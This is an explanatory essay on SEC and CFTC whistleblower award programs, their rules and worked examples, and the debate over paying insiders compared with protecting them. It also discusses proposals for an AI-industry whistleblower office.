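# Whistleblower reward programs as a supplement to examiner expertise

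## What examiners miss and how the SEC and CFTC pay for tips

A whistleblower reward program pays people who give a government authority information about lawbreaking if it leads to a successful case. Two of the best-known American programs belong to financial regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the markets in stocks, bonds and investment funds, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, swaps and other derivatives. Congress created both programs in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. When a case succeeds, the agency pays its tipsters a sum equal to 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects.

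A regulator's staff see a firm from outside, briefly, and often with less specialist training than the people whose work they inspect. An insider, meaning a current or former employee, contractor or officer with first-hand knowledge of the firm, may already know what the staff would need months to find, which is one argument for paying for tips. The same argument now applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, since few officials know those models as well as the engineers who build them. Whether insiders could supply the missing knowledge depends on what the officials lack and what the existing programs pay for.

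### What an examiner does and does not see

An examiner is an outside official who inspects a regulated firm's records, systems and conduct. An SEC examination of an investment adviser usually begins with a letter asking for documents such as trading records, client statements, fee calculations and the compliance manual. The examiners read what the firm sends, check a sample of transactions against its stated policies, interview staff and often visit the office. Most examinations end with a letter listing deficiencies for the firm to correct. If examiners see signs of a serious violation, they can refer the matter to the enforcement division, whose lawyers and accountants can subpoena testimony and documents. The CFTC leaves much of the routine inspection in its markets to the exchanges and to the National Futures Association, an industry body that polices its own members.

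The technical gap is the difference between what a firm's specialists know and what a supervisor's staff can find and understand. It has three parts: access, interpretation and attention. For example, a fund might hold bonds with no market price and value them with a model. In a private chat, the head trader might tell a junior colleague to change one input so that the quarter shows a profit. If the examiners never obtain the chat, the problem is access. If they have the whole model but don't see that the input is absurd, because nobody on the team has priced such a bond, the problem is interpretation. If they could understand the model but spend their three-week examination on fee disclosures, the problem is attention, meaning that they don't know where to look.

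A subpoena helps examiners get evidence but does little to help them interpret it. Hiring a former bond trader improves an agency's interpretation and probably its attention, but the trader still cannot read a chat that the firm has not handed over. A tip can help with access, interpretation or attention, though much depends on who sends it. The junior colleague can supply the chat and tell the examiners to look at the bonds, but explaining why the input is wrong takes someone who understands the model, and the person who saw the misconduct may not.

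Some tipsters do cover all three. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a tipster who came forward during an investigation. The tipster helped staff understand complicated transactions among numerous entities, pointed them to key witnesses and documents, and helped them prepare subpoenas. The SEC credited the tipster with saving significant staff time. This is the agency's own account of one case, and nobody can check what its staff would have worked out alone, but it shows investigators using an insider to explain transactions as well as to supply information.

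### Protection laws, internal channels and awards

The term "whistleblower policy" often covers three different tools. A protection law forbids retaliation (dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, a lawsuit or other harm done to someone for reporting) and gives the victim a remedy. An internal channel, such as a hotline, lets people raise concerns within the company, sometimes anonymously. The company runs the channel and decides how to handle the reports. An award is money an authority pays to a whistleblower whose information led to a successful enforcement action.

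A legislature can protect whistleblowers without paying them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud and requires those companies' audit committees to set up a channel for complaints about accounting, but it provides no awards. Dodd-Frank added awards and also prohibited employers from retaliating against people who give the SEC information about possible violations (SEC 2011). An employee who sues successfully under that provision can get the job back, with twice the lost pay. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that this remedy covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee fired after telling only a manager has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley or some other law.

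The False Claims Act of 1863 gives whistleblowers more power than either the SEC or CFTC program. A private person who knows of fraud against the government can sue the wrongdoer on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery, generally 15 to 30 percent. The Justice Department may take over the case, but if it declines, the private person can usually continue alone. SEC and CFTC tipsters cannot pursue a case on the government's behalf, and they receive no award if the agency does not act on their tip.

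### From tip to payment at the SEC

Section 922 of the Dodd-Frank Act added section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which is why the SEC's rules under it have numbers such as 21F-4 and 21F-17. A tipster starts by filing a form called a TCR (tip, complaint or referral), online or on paper, and signs it under penalty of perjury. Sending the information to a newspaper or another agency is not enough by itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a person who first reports through the company's internal procedures, or to certain other authorities, has 120 days to bring the same information to the SEC. The SEC then treats the tip as if it had arrived on the day of the earlier report, so an employee who reports internally first does not lose priority to a colleague who reaches the SEC sooner.

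SEC staff sort the tips and pass the promising ones on. To earn an award, a whistleblower must provide information that "led to" a successful case, which can happen in two main ways under Rule 21F-4. A tip can be specific, credible and timely enough to make the staff open an examination or investigation, or look into different conduct within one already open, provided the eventual case rests at least partly on the conduct it described. Or the tip can concern something the staff were already looking at, in which case it must have contributed significantly to the outcome. A tip may well go to examiners first, but the whistleblower is paid only if a successful enforcement case follows, however much the tip improved the examination.

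To qualify as a covered action, that case must end with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions, including penalties, repayment of unlawful profits, and interest. According to the SEC's program page, the threshold is based on what a court or the agency orders the wrongdoer to pay, while the award is a percentage of what the government collects. Money from a related action, such as a criminal case that the Justice Department brings based on the same information, can increase the amount used to calculate the award.

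The SEC then posts a Notice of Covered Action on its website. Tipsters have to watch for the notice, and anyone who thinks their tip contributed has 90 calendar days to apply on a second form, the WB-APP. A group of officials called the Claims Review Staff studies the application and the investigators' account of how they used the tip, then issues a preliminary determination recommending a percentage or a denial. The claimant can ask to see the record and contest the result. The staff's proposed decision then goes to the commissioners, and it becomes the final order if none of them asks for a review within 30 days. A claimant can appeal a denial to a federal court, but can't appeal the size of an award within the 10–30 percent range, which the statute leaves to the agency.

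The SEC pays awards from the Investor Protection Fund, which it finances entirely from sanctions that violators pay. An award therefore does not reduce what harmed investors recover in the case or draw on the agency's yearly appropriation. However, the fund does not guarantee payment. The tipster who helped the SEC's staff through the complicated transactions won an award but received no money when the order came out, because the SEC had not yet collected anything from the defendants.

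### Who can claim

A tip must be voluntary, which means the tipster has to come forward before the SEC, or one of several other authorities, directs a request on the same subject to that person or that person's lawyer. An employee who waits for an investigator's question before answering truthfully has no claim to an award. A letter to the firm as a whole does not by itself make an employee's later tip involuntary. The program therefore pays people for telling officials what the officials had not yet thought to ask them, which suits the attention part of the technical gap fairly well.

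The information must also be original, meaning that it comes from the tipster's independent knowledge or independent analysis and that the SEC does not already have it from someone else. A later tipster can still qualify by materially adding to what the agency has. Independent knowledge means facts that the tipster did not get from public sources. It can be second-hand, such as a colleague's description of the scheme.

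Outsiders can qualify through independent analysis, so "insider program" is a slightly misleading name for what Congress set up. Independent analysis is the tipster's own evaluation of material, which may be entirely public, that reveals something the public does not generally know. For example, an investor who compares a company's reported sales with its published electricity use and concludes that the factory could not have made the goods can qualify without having visited the factory. In guidance that accompanied its 2020 rule amendments, the SEC (2020) said the analysis must offer insight beyond what would be reasonably apparent to the agency from the public material. Simply forwarding a news article does not meet this test. A successful outside analyst helps the agency by noticing and interpreting information it could already access.

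The SEC limits which insiders can claim awards. When it proposed its rules, the SEC (2010) said it meant to exclude groups whose professional duties play a critical role in getting firms to comply with the law. Under the final rules, lawyers generally cannot claim awards for information that came to them under privilege. Compliance officers, internal auditors and outside accountants generally cannot claim for what they learned in those roles, and directors and senior officers cannot claim for what others reported to them. The rules make exceptions, such as for a compliance officer who reports to the SEC at least 120 days after raising the matter with the firm's audit committee or chief legal officer, or who reasonably believes disclosure is needed to prevent substantial financial injury to the firm or its investors.

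The exclusions exist because a compliance officer who could collect an award for each discovery might stop fixing problems inside the firm. But they restrict awards for the people with the widest view of the firm's controls. An internal auditor may know how the same problem recurs on five desks, while a trader knows only one. Under the rules, the auditor normally reports internally first, and the award is a fallback for when the firm does nothing.

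A tipster can stay anonymous, even to the SEC, by filing through a lawyer. The client signs the declaration, the lawyer keeps it and submits the tip, and the client must reveal their name to the SEC only before collecting an award. A tipster who files without a lawyer gives the SEC their name, which it must generally keep confidential. Lawyers often work for a share of the award, so they have reason to turn away weak tips and to interpret good ones in a form that investigators can follow. They have little reason to accept a tip about a danger that will never produce a fine.

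### How the SEC sets the amount

The SEC's commissioners decide where in the 10–30 percent range an award falls, and they may consider only the factors listed in Rule 21F-6 (*Criteria for determining amount of award*, in the government's online eCFR). Four factors can raise the award: the significance of the information, the tipster's help, the agency's interest in deterring that kind of violation, and the tipster's use of internal compliance systems. Three can lower it: the tipster's part in the wrongdoing, an unreasonable delay in reporting, and interference with the firm's internal systems. Reporting internally is optional, so an employee who distrusts the firm's hotline can go straight to the SEC and lose only the possible increase for using it.

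The wording on help is the closest either program comes to paying for expertise. Its examples include explaining complex transactions, interpreting key evidence and identifying "new and productive lines of inquiry." The first two help investigators understand what they have, and the third helps them decide where to look. A tipster who only hands over a document can still receive an award, but one who spends a year teaching investigators how the product works has a claim to a larger share.

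Since 2020, the SEC has mostly skipped this weighing for smaller awards. It presumes the full 30 percent if the maximum award would be $5 million or less and it does not reasonably expect later collections to push the maximum above that amount. The tipster must not have taken part in the wrongdoing, interfered with internal systems, or delayed unreasonably, though the SEC can excuse a delay. The agency can also refuse the presumption if the tipster gave only limited assistance or if a maximum award would go against the public interest. Above $5 million, it may use the size of an award only as a reason to increase it.

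A worked example shows how the pieces fit. Suppose a court orders a firm to pay $20 million, and the SEC has so far collected $12 million. The order exceeds $1 million, so an award is possible. The base is the $12 million, which gives a range of

10% × $12 million = $1.2 million to 30% × $12 million = $3.6 million.

If the presumption applies, the award is $3.6 million, which is 30 percent of the $12 million collected. Whether it applies depends on the uncollected $8 million, because 30 percent of the full $20 million would be $6 million, above the $5 million threshold. Thirty percent reaches that threshold when collections total about $16.7 million.

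| What the SEC expects to collect later | Highest possible total award | Does the presumption apply? | Award on the $12 million in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the firm is insolvent | $3.6 million | Yes, if the other conditions hold | $3.6 million |
| Another $4 million | $4.8 million | Yes, if the other conditions hold | $3.6 million |
| All of the remaining $8 million | $6 million | No | $1.2 million to $3.6 million |

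In the last row, the commissioners return to the factors. If they set the award at 20 percent, the tipster receives $2.4 million now and another $1.6 million if the rest is collected. Successful claimants in the same case share a single award, so a second tipster reduces the first one's payment but doesn't increase the total the fund pays.

Under Rule 21F-6, the presumption gives tipsters less incentive to keep explaining in small cases than in large ones. Once a tipster's assistance in a small case is more than "limited," the award is already at the maximum percentage. Further help might still increase the payout by making the case bigger, but it can't raise the percentage.

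### Rule 21F-17

Rewards don't help if employees have signed away their right to talk. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. The SEC can bring a case over an agreement's wording without showing that it silenced anyone. It did so in its first action under the rule, against the engineering contractor KBR in 2015, over a form that warned witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss the matter without the legal department's approval.

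Employment contracts, severance agreements and internal policies can all break the rule. A severance agreement that lets a departing employee talk to the SEC but makes the employee give up any award can also break it, because the SEC considers losing the award an obstacle to reporting. The rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law. This limit matters outside finance, because the rule gives no general right to disclose a dangerous practice to another authority or to the public.

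### The CFTC program and its 2026 rule

Section 748 of the Dodd-Frank Act set up the CFTC program by adding section 23 to the Commodity Exchange Act. Like the SEC, the CFTC pays 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when a voluntary tip with original information leads to sanctions above $1 million, and it accepts anonymous tips filed through a lawyer. The process from application to final order is also nearly the same, with a Claims Review Staff of three to five officials from different parts of the agency and 30 days for any commissioner to call for a full review.

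The CFTC's program differs from the SEC's mostly in its funding and in the agency's discretion. The CFTC's *Whistleblower Award Determination* (2026), a proposal to change its award rules, explains that the agency's Customer Protection Fund can take in new sanctions only when its balance is at or below $100 million, compared with $300 million for the SEC's fund. The CFTC's smaller fund also has more expenses to cover, because it pays for the whistleblower office and customer education as well as awards. This arrangement has caused the agency trouble. When setting the size of awards, the CFTC may consider "potential adverse incentives from oversize awards," and the SEC's list has no similar factor. In 2025 the CFTC moved its whistleblower office from the enforcement division to the general counsel's office, reasoning that deciding claims is closer to judging than to investigating.

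Protection against retaliation came later and remains less settled. The CFTC (2017) reinterpreted its statute as letting it act against retaliating employers itself, and it adopted a ban similar to Rule 21F-17 on impeding communication. The U.S. Senate's *CFTC Whistleblower Protection and Program Improvement Act of 2026* (2026), a bill to amend section 23, would widen the definition of a whistleblower under the retaliation ban. It would also forbid employers to blacklist whistleblowers or try to deny them awards.

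The June 2026 proposal dealt with delay. Since 2012, successful CFTC claimants have waited an average of more than two and a half years between the application deadline and the final order, on top of the years taken by the investigation and the case. The agency worried that potential tipsters would consider this wait when deciding whether reporting was worth the risk. The financial loss is modest. At 5 percent interest, a $3.6 million award paid two and a half years after the application deadline is worth about $3.2 million at the deadline. The uncertainty probably matters more than this loss to someone who has lost a job in the meantime.

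The CFTC's remedy was to copy the SEC's presumption, with the same $5 million threshold and nearly the same exceptions. Under the old rule, its staff had to argue over the exact percentage for every award, even small ones, and a claimant offered 22 percent had reason to contest it. Under the presumption, the only positive factor staff must judge in most small cases is whether the tipster's assistance was more than limited. The agency also considered hiring more staff instead, or setting the threshold at $2 million or $15 million, but preferred $5 million largely because it matched the SEC's. It did not want tipsters, or the lawyers who choose which program to work with, to see its program as the worse one.

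By the CFTC's count, about 82 percent of past successful claims would have fallen under the $5 million threshold. Those awards made up only about a tenth of the money it had paid, since two very large awards account for more than half of the total. In roughly 70 percent of the matters with awards of $5 million or less, the presumption would not have raised the payment, so those claimants would have gained only a faster decision. How much faster is hard to predict, because the CFTC relied on the SEC's 2021 statement that the presumption had helped it process claims faster, and the SEC did not compare waiting times before and after. Staff must also still decide whether a tip was original and voluntary and whether it led to the case, which can take longer than setting the percentage.

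The CFTC has since adopted the rule. Newsroom America carried the notice of approval on September 11, 2026, and Smoak (2026) confirmed the adoption in *CFTC Adopts 30% Presumption for Whistleblower Awards Under $5M*, writing for a whistleblower law firm that had filed comments in support. A tipster with the same $12 million case can now expect the same $3.6 million from either agency, as long as neither agency expects to collect much more.

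## The view that paid insiders can make up for what examiners do not know

Supporters of awards argue that an examiner has to search for a breach, and that most places an examiner looks contain none. The employee who books a false trade, or who sits beside the person booking it, knows about it without searching. An agency short of specialists could therefore search less if it paid the people who already know.

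### Knowledge that comes with the job

*Why Whistleblowing Works* (Kohn, 2024) traces the argument to the criminologist Edwin Sutherland, who coined the term "white-collar crime" in 1939. Kohn is a lawyer for whistleblowers, so he has a stake in the argument. Sutherland observed that arrests for fraud were rare because it happens in secret, often against people who never learn that they are victims. Congress heard similar testimony in 1978. Benjamin Civiletti, then Deputy Attorney General, said that police at the scene of a street crime look for the culprit, while fraud investigators spend most of their effort establishing whether a crime occurred. A former head of the Justice Department's fraud section compared the work to digging for tombs whose builders had added fake passages.

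These witnesses described capable investigators who did not know where to look. More training would have helped those investigators only a little. Kohn favors the remedy Congress adopted in 1986, when it revived the False Claims Act and guaranteed successful whistleblowers a share of the recovery. He argues that most potential whistleblowers weigh what they could gain and lose, much as executives do when deciding whether to break the law, so a government that wants their information has to make reporting a sensible choice.

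Economists reach a similar conclusion by comparing costs. In the standard theory of law enforcement, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, the state must get information about crime by paying police and investigators. Givati (2015), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, objects that someone other than the violator almost always has the information already. He adds that an award only moves money from one person to another, while an investigation uses up people's time. If an examiner costs $200,000 a year, $3.6 million pays for 18 years of work that could have gone to something else. An award of the same size uses up only the effort of checking the tip, though that effort is considerable if there are enough bad tips.

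Several writers on AI think insiders have an even greater advantage in that field. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) expects employees and contractors to see many risks from advanced AI before auditors, regulators or the public do. Outsiders have little to look for, because data centers and chips are the only inputs to AI research with much physical presence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also points out that the research needs relatively few chips. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects AI whistleblowers to be a key source of information no matter how good the government's other methods become.

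### The chance that somebody reports

A short formula shows why supporters expect so much from insiders. Let *p* be the chance that an examiner finds a particular breach, *n* the number of insiders who know about it, and *r* the chance that each of them reports it. The breach stays hidden only if the examiner misses it and every insider keeps quiet. If all these events are independent, the chance of that is (1 − p)(1 − r)^n, so the chance that the agency learns of the breach is

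1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)^n.

Suppose an examiner has a 5 percent chance of finding a breach, and 20 insiders each have a 3 percent chance of reporting it. The agency then learns of the breach with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.97^20, or about 48 percent. Doubling the examiner's chance to 10 percent raises this only to 51 percent, while doubling each insider's chance to 6 percent raises it to 72 percent. With probabilities like these, an agency with a fixed budget would do better to spend it on encouraging insiders to report than on training examiners.

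Much of this result depends on the independence assumption, but if one employee is too frightened to report, their coworkers probably are too. They share a manager and a legal department, and they have seen what happened to the last person who complained. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit and expect people who report to suffer socially as a result. Employees may also hold shares in the company they would be reporting.

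In every row of the table below, each insider has a 3 percent chance of reporting on average, and the examiner's chance is still 5 percent.

| How the 20 insiders' decisions are related | Chance the agency learns of the breach |
|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 48% |
| In half of firms each has a 6% chance of reporting; in the rest nobody reports | 39% |
| In one firm in ten each has a 30% chance; in the rest nobody reports | 14% |
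| All 20 report or none does | 8% |

Extra insiders help less as willingness to report becomes more concentrated in a few firms. Where employees report freely, another report adds little to those already made, and where they are afraid to report, no one does. Extra insiders also help less when people wait for someone else to report. If the number of people who know doubles to 40 but each becomes half as likely to report, the chance that at least one of them reports stays at 48 percent.

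Supporters can fairly reply that a shared fear can also lift for everyone at once. A well-publicized award or a trusted office might turn a silent firm into an open one, and the last three rows show how much that would help. The formula counts every report as a discovery, so its result is an upper limit for an agency that sometimes misreads or ignores its tips.

### When reporting is worth the risk

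What determines *r*? In the economists' account, a person reports if the expected award plus the moral satisfaction of reporting is greater than the expected loss from retaliation:

(chance of an award × its size) + moral satisfaction > (chance of retaliation × the loss).

A hypothetical engineer would lose $2 million in shares and future pay if the company retaliated, and puts the chance of retaliation at 60 percent, so the expected loss is $1.2 million. A successful case would bring the engineer $3.6 million, but only one tip in ten of this kind succeeds, so the expected award is $360,000. The engineer stays silent unless doing the right thing is worth more than $840,000 to them.

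Some people would accept that loss, and a few have lost much more. Kohn complains that enforcement before 1986 depended on such people, whom he estimates at one in a thousand. Awards are meant to persuade the others. But an engineer who felt no moral pull would need the prospect of a $12 million award, which would require $40 million in collected sanctions at 30 percent, or $120 million at 10 percent. Where fines are small, an SEC-style percentage won't persuade well-paid people unless they are already almost willing to report.

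Moral satisfaction is the hardest term to pin down. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, compared three motives for employees to report against their own interest: to clear their conscience, to benefit society, or to punish the employer. In their model the authorities offer no awards and choose only how readily to pursue complaints and how heavily to punish. The best policy depends on the motive, but it generally sets penalties below the maximum and leaves some complaints unpursued, even if pursuing them costs nothing.

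If every complaint led to an investigation and a crushing fine, an employee with a grudge could do enormous damage over a trivial breach. But someone who wants to benefit society has little reason to write to an agency that never acts. Beri and Baker therefore concluded that program designers need evidence about motives, and they found at least some moral motive in most of the 30 well-known whistleblowers they studied.

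### How large the award should be

In Givati's model, a larger award is not always better, even when its cost is not a concern. An employer decides whether to break the law, and an employee decides whether to report. Reporting harms the employee personally, for example through ostracism or a damaged career. The employee can also make a false report, which has some chance of succeeding.

The best award at first rises with how much whistleblowers stand to lose, because it takes more money to get them to report. Beyond some point, it drops to zero, because society does better to tolerate the violation than to have employees ruin themselves exposing it. Beri and Baker rely on the first part of this result when they argue for generous awards in AI, where careers are lucrative and companies may have strong reasons to retaliate. They do not discuss the drop to zero. That omission is probably defensible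 for violations that could kill many people, since the harm would outweigh almost any loss to the whistleblower, but less so for a paperwork offense.

Givati (2017) argues in a later article, *Of Snitches and Riches*, that the award should also depend on the violator's gain relative to the penalty. Suppose one breach earns a firm $4 million and carries a $20 million fine, and a lesser breach earns $1 million and carries a $2 million fine. The first is deterred if the chance of being fined is above 20 percent, but the second requires a chance above 50 percent. The lesser breach therefore needs more reporting and a larger award. If the fine is smaller than the gain, even certain detection won't deter the firm, which is why Beri and Baker want sanctions high enough to offset the profit a company expects from breaking the law.

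By the same logic, a young employee at a start-up should get a larger award than a car worker close to retirement, because the start-up employee risks more future earnings. Givati notes that neither the SEC nor the tax authority considers such factors when it sets an award. The SEC presumes 30 percent for smaller awards regardless of these factors.

False reports can weaken deterrence, because a firm has reason to obey the law only if obeying makes a penalty less likely. In the $4 million example, violators must be at least 20 percentage points more likely to pay the fine than innocent firms. If false reports lead to fines for 10 percent of innocent firms, violators must face a chance above 30 percent. In Givati's model, the best award is then larger, because the extra money increases true reports more than false ones. But if false reports succeed often enough, an award large enough to deter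 violations would very likely bring in false reports too, and the best award is again zero.

The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, answers that a false report earns nothing, because the government pays only after prosecutors have vetted the information and won a case with it. Beri and Baker similarly argue that the number of false tips matters less than how many tips succeed. Both replies depend on the agency's ability to tell true tips from false ones. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino (2017) make this condition explicit in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*. They favor larger awards and tougher penalties for lying where retaliation is severe, and report that fraudulent tips have not been a major problem for several American programs. But they conclude that such programs are not viable where whistleblower protection is poor and courts often make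 mistakes.

Givati's finding that awards work better than investigators has the same limit, since it holds when the risk of a false report is small. An agency that lacks technical knowledge is easier to fool, so the supervisors who most need help from insiders may be the least able to keep that risk small.

Award size also affects whether employees report problems inside the firm. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), raising the award for going to the authorities at first makes internal reporting more likely, then less likely, until it stops altogether. Internal reports can prevent harm, while external reports mainly deter it. An award so large that nobody tells the company first would therefore be a mistake when the company could fix the danger quickly.

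### Conspirators who cannot trust one another

Awards bring in information, and supporters claim that they also prevent wrongdoing, because each participant has to wonder who will talk first. Senator Jacob Howard defended the original False Claims Act in 1863 as a way of "setting a rogue to catch a rogue." The idea suits fraud well because, as the law-and-economics paper *Whistle Blowing* points out, the best witnesses often took part. Participants can still collect SEC awards, but if they hesitate, a colleague may report first.

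Becker's theory gives a rough measure of the effect. A firm that cares only about money breaks the law when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. With a $20 million penalty and a 5 percent chance of paying it, a breach is profitable if it gains the firm more than $1 million. If the chance is 48 percent, the gain has to exceed about $9.7 million. If willingness to report clusters in one firm in ten, as in the third row of the table, the average chance is 14 percent and the threshold is about $2.9 million. Firms that know their staff are too frightened to talk still face only the 5 percent chance from examiners alone.

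Firms can adapt by telling fewer people. In the original example, cutting the number of insiders from 20 to five lowers the chance of discovery from 48 to about 18 percent. But a scheme that needs 20 specialists may not work with five, and supporters can count that difficulty as deterrence too. A firm that can carry out its wrongdoing with a few loyal people faces a much lower risk of discovery.

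### The tipster as a teacher

The claim most relevant to expertise is that insiders can teach an agency to interpret its evidence, as one SEC tipster did with complicated transactions. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, gives the example of Volkswagen, which had fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators had noticed the discrepancy, but the company kept giving them technical-sounding excuses. In August 2015 an employee defied supervisors' instructions and told the regulators what the software did. Volkswagen admitted this shortly afterward.

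The regulators already had suspicious data and knew where to look, so the employee largely supplied interpretation. They learned more from one sentence by someone who knew the design than from months of correspondence with the firm. The case is weaker evidence for awards, because the employee appears to have spoken up during the regulators' own inquiry, which might not count as voluntary under the SEC's rules, and nothing suggests that money was the motive. It shows that an insider can explain what examiners don't understand, provided the agency has staff who recognize that the explanation is what they were missing.

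### A whistleblower office for AI

*Certified Safe* proposes requiring developers to obtain a regulator's approval before training or releasing the most capable models. It argues that regulators could detect unauthorized training fairly easily, because training takes so much computing power, but that secret use of a finished model inside the company would be much harder to detect. A company might copy a model as soon as supervised training ends and have its own engineers use it before approval. Examiners would see nothing unusual from outside, but every engineer using the model would know about it. The paper therefore recommends rewards and stronger protection for employees who report, citing the SEC's program.

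Beri and Baker go further by proposing a dedicated office to receive and investigate tips from across the AI industry. They suggest that whistleblower programs could help enforce domestic AI rules, international agreements, and export controls on AI chips. They know of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical.

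Their office would pay a percentage of the sanction, starting from the range the SEC and CFTC use and possibly going higher. The award would always be smaller than the sanction. Otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation, collect the award, pay the fine and split the difference. Auditors and others who already have strong reasons to report might get less or nothing. Employees could file anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform, and the law would forbid retaliation. The office would offer witness protection to people facing threats of violence, and perhaps visas to informants abroad. It would also advise employees who aren't sure whether what they have seen is a violation, which could matter a lot where the rules are new.

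Beri and Baker acknowledge that paying people might weaken their moral motives, but they consider the experimental evidence conflicting and think the benefits of awards outweigh this risk. They advise introducing the program gradually, because companies might cite a very generous one as a reason to resist audits. They discuss only how to attract tips, and treat processing them as a separate problem that needs enough money and staff. Their proposal therefore still depends on the agency having people who can judge the tips it receives.

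*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) lists financial rewards as one of several ways to encourage reporting, alongside training, hiring practices and a company's safety culture. In AI, some supporters of awards have asked for legal protections instead. The National Whistleblower Center backs the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would protect people who report AI dangers. *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (National Law Review, 2025) says the law should see complaints "welcomed and rewarded." Its list of seven things the bill must contain includes jury trials, full compensation for retaliation and a ban on contracts that restrict reporting, but no award.

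## The view that protection and safe channels are enough without payment

People who favor protection and safe channels without payment think most insiders stay quiet because they fear what they could lose by reporting. A protection law and a safe channel reduce that potential loss, while an award increases what the employee can gain.

The engineer in the earlier example faced an expected loss of $1.2 million from retaliation and had an expected award of $360,000. A protection law would help this engineer as much as the award if it cut the expected loss by 30 percent, either by discouraging retaliation or by making employers pay for it. If the law fully compensates victims in half of all cases, the expected loss falls to $600,000, and the engineer reports if doing the right thing is worth more than that to them. That threshold is $840,000 with the award alone and $240,000 with both.

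Protection does well here because it doesn't depend on a fine. Only one tip in ten earns the engineer an award, but the law covers all ten. However, even a perfect law only reduces the loss from reporting to zero, so an employee who doesn't care about the misconduct still has no reason to report it. The approach works if many insiders already want to speak. Beri and Baker offer some support for this, having found moral motives in most of their 30 cases, though people who reported may differ from those who stayed silent.

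### The European Union's design

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people without paying them. The European Commission adopted the original package in April 2018 without considering financial incentives, as noted in *The Inside Track* (Lockhart, 2024), a study of award programs by a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank.

Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the sender within three months what they are doing about it. Each member state must also name authorities to receive reports, and an employee can go straight to one of them. These authorities too must give the sender feedback, normally within three months. That could help an agency that has misread a technical tip, because the sender gets a chance to object.

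The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and colleagues who help a whistleblower. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, but their motives don't matter. A company that dismisses a whistleblower must prove that it had another reason. This helps employees greatly, because they rarely have a document showing why the company acted. The directive applies to breaches of EU law in listed fields such as financial services and product safety, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording. Member states may offer whistleblowers financial assistance, but the directive gives them no share of any fine.

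### The British regulators' note

*Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), makes the fullest official case against payment. The FCA polices conduct in Britain's financial markets, and the PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. A parliamentary commission had called for research into American awards, and the FCA's head, Martin Wheatley, had earlier said that the agency was "absolutely interested" in cash incentives, according to Pinsent Masons' *MPs back stronger protections for UK whistleblowers*. The two regulators opposed payment after their staff visited the SEC, the CFTC and the Justice Department in autumn 2013 and the FCA lent an employee to the SEC.

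The regulators' argument about who benefits matters most for examiners. Less than 1 percent of British whistleblowing cases led to a financial penalty, because most tips helped supervisors rather than enforcement lawyers. The FCA expected about 1,200 cases in 2014, so perhaps a dozen at most would have led to an American-style award. The other tips could still have improved supervision, but the people who sent them would have received nothing. The regulators reported that whistleblowers wanted "better protection for all whistleblowers rather than large payments to a tiny minority."

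The FCA's caseload also more than doubled in two years without awards, growing by 55 percent in 2012 and 42 percent in 2013. The banking scandals of that period may explain much of the growth, so the increase is weak evidence that better channels were responsible.

The regulators' conclusion about results was poorly supported. They found "as yet no empirical evidence" that awards brought in more or better tips, yet concluded that awards "will not encourage whistleblowing." They visited about two years after the SEC's program opened, when the American agencies had paid only a handful of people, which was too early to know whether awards worked.

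The regulators also complained that awards need a complex, costly bureaucracy and generate large legal fees. Those costs are real, though the lawyers who earn the fees also screen out some weak tips. The regulators proposed instead to make a senior manager at each firm personally accountable for its whistleblowing procedures. Supporters of awards kept contesting the note, and Woods, the PRA's chief executive, was still answering them four years later (Woods 2018).

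### Moral motives and the charge of betrayal

In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood would discourage altruistic donors. Opponents of awards expect the same effect among whistleblowers. An employee who would have reported on principle may feel that the money turns a public service into the sale of colleagues' secrets.

The offer adds $360,000 to the engineer's expected payoff but may reduce the moral satisfaction of reporting. It backfires if the lost satisfaction is worth more to the engineer than $360,000. If any offer of money causes this loss, regardless of the amount, a small or unlikely award is riskier than a large and likely one. A program that pays a dozen people a year could weaken the moral motives of many others who will never receive an award.

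Nobody has to apply for an award, so people who dislike the idea can report without applying for one. That may satisfy their conscience, but others can still suspect them of acting for money. Jo Mackie, a lawyer quoted by Ward-Brennan (2026) in *'Moral hazard'*, called a British plan for awards "fundamentally flawed" because people would always question a whistleblower's financial motives.

Suspicion about a witness's motives is most damaging in a criminal trial, where the defense can tell the jury that the witness stands to profit from a conviction. The British regulators raised this problem in 2014. It matters less at the SEC, which brings civil cases and can often prove them with documents. A genuine email is equally good evidence whether or not the person who supplied it hopes to be paid.

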